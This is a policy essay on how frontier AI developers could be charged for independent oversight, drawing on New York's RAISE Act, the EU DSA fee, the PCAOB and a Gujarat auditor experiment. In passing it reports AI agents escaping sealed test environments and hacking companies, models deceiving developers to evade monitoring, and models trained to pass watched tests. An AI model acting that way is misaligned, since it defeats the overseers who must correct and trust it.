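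The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, however. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. During 2026, AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If a break-in like this injured nobody, the developer would probably have to report it only if it also involved that kind of deception.

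DIGIT may share the reports and summaries with other government bodies, but the public cannot obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. From 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. A federal institute could therefore learn the details of a failure, while METR or a university would see only the aggregated information. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

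The developers write the summaries themselves, and the act gives DIGIT no right to test their models. DIGIT can consider additional reporting requirements, such as information on what happened after an incident, but the companies would probably still prepare this information themselves. The assessment will therefore mainly pay for people who can tell when a company's document leaves something out.

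### Britain's gambling levy

Britain has already replaced voluntary donations from the gambling industry with a legal charge. Companies previously had to give something each year to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, but they chose the amount, and some gave as little as £1. A charity, GambleAware, collected and distributed most of the money. Some researchers refused to accept it because of where it came from, and in 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped taking it too. The government wanted the legal charge to make funding predictable, fairly shared among the companies and independent of them.

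The Gambling Act 2005 allowed ministers to impose a levy on gambling operators, but they did not use the power until April 2025. Online operators pay 1.1% of the money they keep after paying out winnings, betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%, and lower-risk businesses such as bingo halls pay 0.1% or 0.2%. An operator that does not pay can lose its licence.

The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's main research funder, runs the research programme, and the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, receives part of the research money. An online company that keeps £500 million after paying out winnings owes £5.5 million, of which £1.1 million goes to research, and the company has no say in which studies UKRI funds.

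GambleAware, which had relied on donations, announced in 2025 that it would close because the levy was replacing its role. An AI levy paid only to public institutes could also lead non-profit evaluators to close, if donors decided that the state had taken over the work.

The gambling levy is a better precedent for funding AI safety research than for funding tests of particular models. UKRI mostly pays for studies of gambling and its harms, which rarely decide whether a company may sell a particular product, whereas an AI institute's report on a new model could cost its developer a lot of money. Britain also has a stronger means of enforcing payment, because gambling companies need a licence to operate and can lose it. New York forbids developers to operate without paying, but it has not issued them licences that it could revoke.

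### Prices, small firms and permission to take risks

Developers may pass the cost on to their customers. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to bear it "rather than end users", but legislators can decide only who makes the payment. How much customers cover depends on competition and how the charge works. If a developer passed on a 0.1% levy in full, a $20 monthly subscription would cost two cents more. Charging users in this way is arguably fairer than general taxation, because the people who use the models pay for checking them.

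How the bill is divided matters more to smaller firms than the total. If five developers split $10.4 million equally, a newcomer with $520 million in revenue would pay 0.4% of its revenue, while a company with $50 billion would pay about 0.004%. Basing shares on revenue would remove the larger company's advantage. New York's $500 million revenue threshold already exempts most small firms, but it also exempts a developer that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing. A proposed successor, the RAISE Act 2.0, would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Those developers would presumably also have to help pay for DIGIT.

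Critics can also call a levy a hidden tax, since an agency charges an industry for its spending without a public vote on a tax rate. In New York, though, DFS can charge only what it costs to administer the act, and the state constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, so legislators still vote on the department's budget. They could still cut DIGIT's funding, but they would have less reason to, because the cut would save taxpayers nothing. Kalkar and colleagues would add a publicly accountable body to approve the budget and fees, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board that oversees American company auditors.

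The charge is harder to defend if every state copies it. Ten offices with New York's initial budget would cost developers $104 million a year, largely to review the same documents. The White House already objects to a patchwork of state AI laws. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but developers that comply this way must still pay the charge. A single federal levy would avoid the duplication, though it would need support in Congress.

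Finally, companies might treat payment as permission to take risks. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that when some day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, late collections roughly doubled. Parents apparently now saw the extra time as something they were paying for, and late collections stayed high after the fine ended.

Unlike that fine, New York's assessment does not rise when a developer takes more risk. The act also leaves other legal duties in place, so victims can still sue under other laws. The penalties, however, are closer to the Haifa case. A large developer that failed to file its disclosure statement for a year would owe $365,000. Even if the attorney general won a further $1 million for a first violation, the total would be less than 0.3% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

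## How a compulsory contribution from developers could be designed

New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of overseeing them, but its RAISE Act leaves open how to divide that cost among them. Any compulsory contribution needs rules on how to divide the cost, who is liable, who controls the money and what happens to a company that refuses to pay. Three existing charges from other industries show some of the options.

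The European Union charges the largest online platforms and search engines for their supervision under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on illegal content and other online harms. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, recovers the cost of its work under the Online Safety Act. In the United States, listed companies pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created to inspect company auditors.

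| | EU supervisory fee | Ofcom online safety fee | PCAOB support fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Providers of designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Providers with at least £250 million in qualifying revenue, unless their UK revenue is below £10 million | Listed companies above a size threshold, and securities brokers |
| Measure for each share | Monthly users in the EU | Qualifying worldwide revenue | Market value, or net capital for brokers |
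| Profit cap | 0.05% of worldwide profit | None | None |
| Who controls the budget | The Commission, within the EU budget | Ofcom, within a spending limit that it agrees with the Treasury | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

### Who pays, and in proportion to what

If only frontier developers pay the levy, each funds a large share of the budget. With five developers, at least one must pay 20% or more. The PCAOB avoids this by billing thousands of listed companies instead of relying on the audit firms it inspects. An AI body could similarly charge large businesses that buy AI services. Its budget would then depend little on any single developer, but it would have to collect from many companies that had never trained a model.

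A size threshold also creates a sudden jump in what developers owe. If a levy of 0.2% applies to all of a developer's revenue once it passes $500 million, a company with $499 million owes nothing and one with $501 million owes about $1 million. Charging only the revenue above the threshold would cut the second company's bill to $2,000.

Company groups can move revenue and staff between subsidiaries, so an AI law could make a developer and its parent company each liable for the whole contribution. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), which contains the detailed rules for the EU fee, already does this for every company to which a designation decision is addressed.

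The base, the measure that sets each developer's share, is harder to choose. User numbers suit social media better than AI. A developer can count the people who open its chatbot, but many others use its models through another company's software, and some of the riskiest use takes place inside the developer before a model is released.

AI revenue is a better measure of how widely customers use the models, but it is hard to separate from a large technology company's other revenue. If an office software subscription includes an AI assistant, the company can attribute most of the price to the software. Ofcom has a similar problem. It charges only for revenue from the regulated parts of a service, and a company with mixed income must apportion it on a just and reasonable basis. Ofcom initially estimated the fee at about 0.02% to 0.03% of the regulated revenue, so most companies would save little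 by minimising the share they count as regulated.

Profit is easier to find in audited accounts and reflects ability to pay. But it is a weak guide to risk, since a developer can train a dangerous model while losing billions. A levy based on capital spending would capture companies that build data centres but miss a developer that rents all its computing from them, unless the law also counted rent.

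Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is probably the measure closest to the risk a body has to examine, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Developers must already estimate it to know whether they have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since developers could otherwise easily stay under the threshold by shifting training to those stages. But outsiders cannot easily check the figure, and a developer that found a way to build an equally dangerous model with half the compute would halve the amount on which its contribution is calculated.

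### The formula for a capped share

All three older charges recover costs: somebody sets the budget first, and the rate follows from it. Britain's gambling levy, by contrast, has fixed rates, which are easier for companies to plan around. A cap protects a company from a bill it cannot afford, but it also means that others have to pay more. The calculation has two parts:

- bill = the smaller of the company's cap and (rate × the company's base)
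- rate = the figure at which all the bills add up to the budget

If no company reaches its cap, the rate is the budget divided by the total base. Otherwise, the rate has to rise for the companies below their caps. The EU does this in rounds. It calculates every company's share, reduces any share that exceeds the cap to the cap, and divides the unpaid amount among the companies still below theirs. It repeats this until no unpaid amount is left. The method fails if the caps add up to less than the budget.

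### Three firms and a $100 million budget

Suppose Aspen and Birch are profitable technology groups with many other businesses, while Cedar is a specialist AI developer that still loses money.

| Firm | AI revenue | Group profit | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | $20 billion | $45 billion | 3 × 10^27 operations |
| Birch | $10 billion | $15 billion | 1 × 10^27 operations |
| Cedar | $20 billion | −$8 billion | 6 × 10^27 operations |

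If the contribution is based on revenue, the rate is 0.2% and Cedar pays as much as Aspen. If it is based on profit, Cedar pays nothing. If it is based on compute, Cedar pays more than the other two combined. The first three columns of figures in the next table show these results.

| Firm | Revenue | Profit | Compute | Revenue, with a profit cap | Revenue, with a mixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
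| Aspen | $40 million | $75 million | $30 million | $70 million | $53.3 million |
| Birch | $20 million | $25 million | $10 million | $30 million | $26.7 million |
| Cedar | $40 million | $0 | $60 million | $0 | $20 million |

In the fourth column of figures, revenue is still the base, but each bill is limited to 0.2% of group profit. The caps are $90 million for Aspen, $30 million for Birch and zero for Cedar. Cedar's $40 million is first split between the other two in proportion to their AI revenues, which takes Aspen to $66.7 million and Birch to $33.3 million. Birch is then $3.3 million over its cap, so Aspen pays the excess too and ends at $70 million. Aspen therefore pays 70% of the budget and Cedar pays nothing, although they have the same AI revenue. This is unfair, and it also makes the body depend heavily on one company.

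The EU's cap of 0.05% of profits would be too low to raise $100 million here. Aspen would owe at most $22.5 million and Birch $7.5 million, leaving the body $70 million short. The payers would need combined profits of at least $200 billion to cover the full amount.

A mixed cap reduces the problem. In the last column, the limit is 0.2% of profit or 0.1% of AI revenue, whichever is greater. Cedar then pays $20 million, half its uncapped share, and the other two divide the rest without reaching their own limits. A start-up with no revenue still pays nothing. This is probably the better choice for frontier AI because some leading developers have large revenues and no profits.

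### The European fee in practice

The EU's supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act (DSA) has already shifted the burden from loss-making to profitable companies. When the first fees were due in 2023, Snapchat's owner confirmed it would pay nothing, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Amazon had made a loss the previous year and looked likely to pay nothing too. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* quotes Meta's complaint that profitable companies "have to pay a disproportionate share of the total", even when a loss-making rival had more users or made more work for the regulator. Meta has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is right that profitable companies must cover more of the total when loss-making ones pay nothing.

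The same could soon happen with an AI developer. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026. A designation takes effect four months after the Commission notifies the provider, and the fee depends partly on how many days the designation applies during the year. OpenAI therefore appears to fall within the scheme from the end of 2026. But the fee's cap depends on the previous year's profit, and OpenAI lost money in 2025, so it will probably owe nothing at first.

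Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills in court and won, though on a narrow point. The Commission had bought estimates of user numbers from two data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, because the companies counted their users in different ways and some claimed confidentiality. It attached its method to each company's bill. The General Court held in *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) that the Commission could use one method for every company, but had to set it out in a delegated act. This matters because the European Parliament and the member states can veto a delegated act before it takes effect, but not a bill.

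The judges found no fault with the duty to pay. They annulled the bill but kept its effects in place, so that the Commission would not have to refund money it needed for supervision. The Commission has up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final to correct the method. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported appeals in January. If they are still pending, the 12 months have not begun.

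The court did not rule on TikTok's objections to the profit cap, which is the more important question for anyone copying the scheme. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat have raised it again in new cases, which dispute the use of a whole group's profits as well as the user figures (MLex, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*, 2026). Euronews (2025) counted five cases in March 2025, and a year later there were eleven.

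Fees under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are small for the companies involved. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Companies may still have good reason to spend heavily on lawyers, because a ruling affects every later bill and their share relative to competitors. An AI law should therefore define the base for calculating the contribution in the statute, or in rules the legislature can reject. It should also require developers to report the figures in a common form, with a penalty for false ones, so that the collector does not have to estimate them.

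According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), all providers, even those that went to court, met the deadline for paying their share of the €54.8 million charged in 2025.

### How far American law allows a levy

The US Supreme Court made a federal levy easier to design in June 2025, when it decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research* by six votes to three. The case concerned the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies must pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into the fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adjusts that percentage every quarter, and it had risen to about 36%.

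The challengers argued that Congress had unlawfully given away its power to tax, because it had set neither a rate nor a limit on the total. The majority disagreed because Congress had specified who must pay, which kinds of service to support and for whom, and had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount. The majority read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum, so the FCC may not collect more than the programme needs.

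Congress could thus make frontier developers fund a risk body and leave the rate to an agency, provided that the law named the payers, described the body's tasks and limited the charge to what those tasks cost. The law would not need a dollar limit. A law that let an agency collect whatever it liked for AI safety in general would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. In an older case, *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the court also upheld fees that pipeline operators pay for a federal safety programme, although Congress had left the fee schedule to the transport secretary.

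The 2025 ruling also covers private administrators. A non-profit company forecasts the Universal Service Fund's needs and sends out the bills, but the court accepted this because the company is subordinate to the FCC, which can revise its figures and makes the final decision. A private fund for AI testing would likewise need a public agency above it with real power over the charge. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority, warned that giving broad powers to agencies outside the president's control raises a separate constitutional problem. This would be a difficulty for an AI body that needs independence from the White House.

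The ruling concerns the powers of Congress and does not settle what states may do. States must not discriminate against interstate commerce and must apportion a tax fairly to the business done within their borders. A state levy on developers' worldwide revenue would therefore be legally riskier than one on their revenue in the state.

Even a lawful levy outside the United States can cause a trade dispute. President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considers unfair to American companies. The EU can partly rebut this complaint about the DSA, because the law applies to any service above the user threshold, and nearly half the companies that run the designated services are not American, as Peers notes. A European levy on frontier developers would be harder to defend this way, since most of the likely payers are American.

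### Who approves the budget and who spends it

A body that can set its own levy has little reason to economise, and one whose budget depends on ministers can lose its independence. At the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, the board proposes a budget each year and the SEC approves both the budget and the fee. Companies cannot negotiate their shares of the fee. Such a fee protects a body from companies better than from politicians. The SEC's commissioners are political appointees, and they approved a budget for 2026 about 9% below the previous year's. In 2025 the House of Representatives also passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work into the SEC, although the provision did not survive in the Senate.

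Kalkar and colleagues propose a further division of duties for the private verifiers known as IVOs. One public or independent institution would decide which IVOs are qualified. A fund administrator, housed within that institution but with its own governing body, would collect the fees and choose and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor IVOs could sit on the administrator's governing body.

The administrator would publish a request for an evaluation of, for example, a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Qualified IVOs would bid with a plan of their tests, and an allocation committee would compare their expertise and security before looking at price. The developer could object to the chosen IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick another. The administrator would then pay in stages, for example when the IVO finished collecting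 data and when it delivered its final assessment. Kalkar and colleagues would withhold the findings from the administrator so that it could not reward agreeable ones.

This removes the most direct way for a developer to buy a good result. However, the institution that licenses the evaluators would also house the fund that pays them, so an evaluator's dispute with one part could affect how the other treats it. There will also be little competition between bidders while only a few organisations can test frontier models. If only two evaluators are qualified and one has a conflict of interest, the committee is left with one candidate.

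The fund would have separate accounts for evaluations, shared methods and training, public reporting, administration and a protected reserve. The reserve would pay for repeating a disputed test or investigating an incident, and neither developers nor the original evaluator could block its use. Some unexpected investigations could be funded separately. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to pay for an outside expert's review of a particular problem, and Kalkar and colleagues would allow something similar for AI if the scope and budget were independently approved.

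A reserve would also help the body absorb the loss if a developer sued to recover its contribution. In the uncapped revenue example, the body would lose $40 million in one judgment if Aspen won back its entire share. The General Court spared the Commission such a loss by keeping the annulled bills in effect, but another court might not.

Collecting too much money also causes problems. The Commission estimated the cost of its fee-funded supervision in 2025 at €58.2 million but spent €42.6 million, partly because new staff arrived later than planned. Under the EU rules, it must subtract the difference from its cost estimate for 2027, so the companies that paid the fees have in effect lent it €15.7 million for two years. A new AI body would be prone to the same error, because it would also be trying to hire specialists quickly. It could charge in two instalments and reduce the second if recruitment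 was slow.

The EU fee is assigned revenue, so the Commission can spend it only on specified supervisory tasks. The ordinary EU budget covered other work under the DSA, such as general policy guidance and monitoring national laws, at a cost of €3.6 million in 2025. An AI levy would need a similar distinction between overseeing the companies that pay it and doing research that benefits everybody. If developers paid only for the oversight, taxpayers or donors would still have to fund the research.

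Modest penalties for non-payment can be enough. The EU charges interest on late payments at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's refinancing rate, which makes delay more expensive than borrowing for most large companies. The PCAOB has a stronger method. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company has an overdue fee, unless the company has formally disputed the bill. Listed companies need that opinion, so they pay. An AI law could similarly require cloud providers to check that a developer has paid before renting it computing power for a large training run, although developers with their own data centres would escape this check.

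An AI body that can issue fines should not be allowed to use them to fund itself. The PCAOB spends the penalties it collects on accounting scholarships, so it cannot fill a gap in its budget by punishing more auditors.

### Contributions in kind

A law could also require developers to provide model access, computing credits, staff time and incident data. If these count towards the levy, the law has to give them a value.

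Suppose Cedar owes $40 million and offers to pay $10 million of it in computing credits valued at list price. If the computing costs Cedar only $4 million to provide, Cedar has saved $6 million, and the body has credits that it may be able to use only on Cedar's machines. It would be safer to value the credits at cost and limit them to a small part of the bill. Access to the model should not earn any discount, because the body cannot do its work without access, and a developer that received a discount for it could treat it as negotiable.

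Staff time is similarly hard to value. The Commission puts the average annual cost of one of its officials at about €238,000, including buildings and computing. A body could credit seconded engineers at roughly its own cost per employee, however much their employer paid them. The secondees could explain how a system worked and help to build tools. They should not choose the tests, write the findings, or work on models made by their employer or its competitors.

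Incident data costs less to provide but can be more sensitive. The best safeguard is to decide beforehand who may see it. Under the RAISE Act, New York's DIGIT must restrict access to reports on internal use to authorised staff, and its annual report may not reveal trade secrets. Developers may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but must normally describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An evaluator would need a right to read that full version.

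In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about health and safety data on pesticides, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the constitution, so the government may have to pay compensation if it promises confidentiality and later discloses them. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. An AI statute should therefore state from the start which results the body may publish, because the government might have to compensate developers if it later decided to publish more.

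There is still no agreement on how much protection an evaluation needs. Developers will resist giving access if there is too little protection, but they can hide unfavourable results if there is too much. Kalkar and colleagues criticise Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague, and propose an arbitration authority whose decisions would bind both sides. The authority would need to decide within days, because a ruling three months after a release would be of little use to the evaluator.

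Security affects where the tests take place. If evaluators work on the developer's premises, the model weights stay there, but the company may be able to watch the tests and train later models to pass them. Running the model on the body's own machines keeps the questions secret, but it costs more and makes the body a target for thieves. The Commission already pays for secure data rooms and forensic equipment to supervise platforms, and a body that held frontier model weights would need far stronger defences. For most tests, a sealed environment on the developer's hardware, with logs that only the evaluator can read, may be a sensible compromise.

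Competition law becomes relevant when developers share information with each other. A report that a new agent escaped its test environment could also reveal when the agent will go on sale. If all developers exchanged such reports, they could learn enough to coordinate launches or tacitly agree to spend less on safety. The body should collect the reports and pass on only the technical cause and the remedy, without launch dates, prices or customers.

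In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress exempted companies from federal antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats and defences, but the exemption does not cover price-fixing or dividing up markets. Congress gave the act an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. Protection for AI incident reports would need to be more dependable, because companies' lawyers will advise against sharing if the protection may disappear.

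### Paying for a network that companies use

The World Health Organization (WHO) already runs a scheme that combines cash with contributions in kind. Laboratories around the world send it samples of influenza viruses, which manufacturers use to develop vaccines and tests. In 2007 Indonesia was withholding samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After negotiations, WHO's member states adopted the scheme, called the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in 2011.

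Manufacturers that use the laboratory network pay WHO a yearly sum equal to half the network's running costs. An estimate for 2010 put those costs at $56.5 million, which made the companies' share about $28 million. The companies divide this sum according to bands of influenza product sales, so a large vaccine maker pays more than a small diagnostics company. Most of the money goes to preparing for a pandemic, such as by improving laboratories in poorer countries, and WHO keeps part of it for pandemic response.

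Companies that receive viruses with pandemic potential also sign a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker must choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as production proceeds, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The choice lets companies contribute in ways that suit their strengths. The contract gives WHO a claim against a company even though the framework is not a treaty.

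An AI version could charge developers half the cost of a shared incident database and a library of tests, split in proportion to their AI revenue. Each developer would also choose from a list of other contributions, such as computing power for outside researchers or tools to help smaller companies secure their models. The list would have to exclude model access and incident reports, because every developer must provide those.

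The main difference is that vaccine makers need the virus samples, while a frontier developer can build and sell a model without help from a risk body. A similar contract would therefore give an AI body less leverage unless it had something developers wanted. That might be early warning of attacks on other companies' models, or test results that insurers or government buyers accept. But withholding a warning from a developer that has not paid could leave its users exposed, so the body would have to send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve only less urgent services for contributors.

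## Whether developers' money biases the bodies it pays for

Any levy on developers raises the question of whether a body funded by it can judge those companies fairly. Bollinger and colleagues treat all industry funding as a threat to independence, even when it comes through another foundation. Kalkar and colleagues see a narrower problem, which is that a developer often chooses its evaluator as well as paying it, so an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. In their view, companies could safely pay if somebody else chose the evaluator.

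*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also takes the narrower view. It proposes that each leading developer put perhaps 0.05% of its AI-related capital spending into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. On the paper's spending figures, that came to $10 million to $50 million per company. But contributions would be voluntary, so the fund's managers would still have a reason to keep developers content.

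The stricter view draws partly on psychology and medicine. In the 1990s Max Bazerman and two colleagues argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to be honest. A 2017 Cochrane review found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. But sponsors often design those studies and can choose a weak treatment for comparison, so the figure reflects their control over the research as well as their funding.

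On the narrower view, leniency is a calculation. A false clean report pays when:

- added chance of losing the client through honesty × value of the client's future business > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a developer's future business is worth $5 million to an evaluator, and an honest but unwelcome report makes losing it 40 percentage points more likely. Honesty then costs the evaluator $2 million on average. If a false report has a 10% chance of being exposed, exposure must cost the evaluator more than $20 million to make honesty the better choice. If the developer cannot dismiss the evaluator, the expected loss from honesty falls to zero, and even a small risk of exposure is enough. This calculation leaves out friendship, gratitude and the hope of a job, which worry the stricter side.

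### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes assessors honest comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a private firm they hired themselves. The scheme already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

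Regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers had placed about half of them at random in a new system, which changed four things:

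1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

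Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table gives the gap between the reports and the measurements in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings spread.

| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | Assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
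| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average gap between the auditor's reading and the re-check | −0.30 standard deviations | −0.09 standard deviations |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit in the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new rules, so better auditors cannot explain the result. Firms that skewed their reports in favor of a paying client reported more honestly when the client could not dismiss them.

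The plants also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

Those plants risked the most from an honest report. When the regulator acted on readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for readings less than 50% above the limit. An AI institute that can only publish its findings cannot impose such penalties, so more honest testing might change developers' behaviour less than it changed the factories'.

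### What the experiment could not separate

The researchers introduced the changes as one package because they had too few plants to test each part. Random assignment therefore shows that the package worked, but not which part did the most. Weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus and the re-checks both helped. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Firms that had recently undergone a re-check at an old-system plant also became more accurate at such plants. The researchers expect the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could accept higher pay without reporting more accurately if nobody checked the work, and re-checks would do less if plants could still hire the most lenient firm.

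The experiment also leaves open the main question about a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool and the plants paid nothing into it. This removed the plants' choice of auditor and the plants' money at the same time, so the result fits both the view of Bollinger and colleagues and that of Kalkar and colleagues. It is strong evidence against letting a company hire its own assessor. The experiment did not test a compulsory charge, but one would probably have worked about as well, because a plant that owed the same amount whatever the auditor wrote could not use the payment as a reward.

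Random assignment would be weaker in AI because evaluators would meet the same developers more often. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study, and most could not expect to meet the same client again soon. With only two or three evaluators able to test a frontier model, each would expect to return to the same few developers every year. Duflo and colleagues add that longer assignments may be better where an assessor needs time to learn a client's business, and an evaluator probably needs time to learn a developer's internal systems. Longer assignments would save time but give the evaluator and the developer longer to become close.

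Re-checking results is also harder for AI models. A second laboratory can measure the same chemical at the same outlet, and in Gujarat it usually did so within a couple of weeks. Two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. If a fund paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, it would punish a team that found a danger the other had missed. The fund would do better to give the second team the first team's logs and the same version of the model, and ask it whether the first team's conclusions follow.

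Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform produced benefits of $7,300 per plant at a cost of $1,300. But they measured only two years, and warned that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that failed to get the top AAA rating from one agency could go to another, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Investors relied on these ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating that year were later downgraded.

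The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices, so those downgrades do not prove bias on their own. A study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, is more informative. It compared ratings of the same companies from one agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

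Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did in the years between, and that the gap closed once both agencies charged issuers. This also gives some support to the stricter view, since the agencies became more generous when they began charging issuers. But a rating agency has to win or keep issuers as customers, and a levy that developers owe whatever happens does not create the same need.

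In another study that Duflo and colleagues cite, John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams inside a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. An AI body could similarly separate the staff who negotiate access with developers from those who write the findings.

Reformers tried to change when rating agencies were paid and who chose them. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies requiring banks to pay upfront, which made it harder for a bank to pay only for the rating it liked. Two years later the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new structured securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. Congress replaced that plan with a study, and issuers still choose their agencies.

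Concern for their reputations did not stop the three dominant rating agencies from issuing bad ratings, although they had a great deal to lose. Reputation would probably protect AI testing even less. Mortgage defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings, but a wrong finding that a model is safe may never come to light, or may do so only through the accident the test was meant to prevent.

A developer can also pay its assessor for other work. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Congress later restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. An AI fund would need a similar rule, because an evaluator paid from a neutral pool could otherwise earn much more from the developer by advising it on security.

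### Fees for reviewing drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is closer to what a levy would create. Drug companies have paid it fees since 1992, but they cannot take an application to a more lenient American regulator. They also owe the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

With the money, the agency roughly doubled its drug-review staff, from about 1,300 in 1992 to about 2,500 in 2004. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues concluded in 2003 that review speed depended more on the number of staff than on who paid them. This suggests that tax funding could have achieved the same improvement.

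According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), critics argued from the start that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the industry. The fees came with goals for review speed, and the agency now aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its goals with the companies before each renewal. The industry therefore gained some influence over how quickly the FDA reviews applications, but not control over its decisions.

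Carpenter, the medical researcher Jerry Avorn and a medical student, Evan James Zucker, studied whether the deadlines affected safety, using approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They reported in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs shortly before a deadline, and that these drugs later had more safety problems. They estimated that these drugs had about five times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, but the estimate was very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn. Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, was approved close to a deadline.

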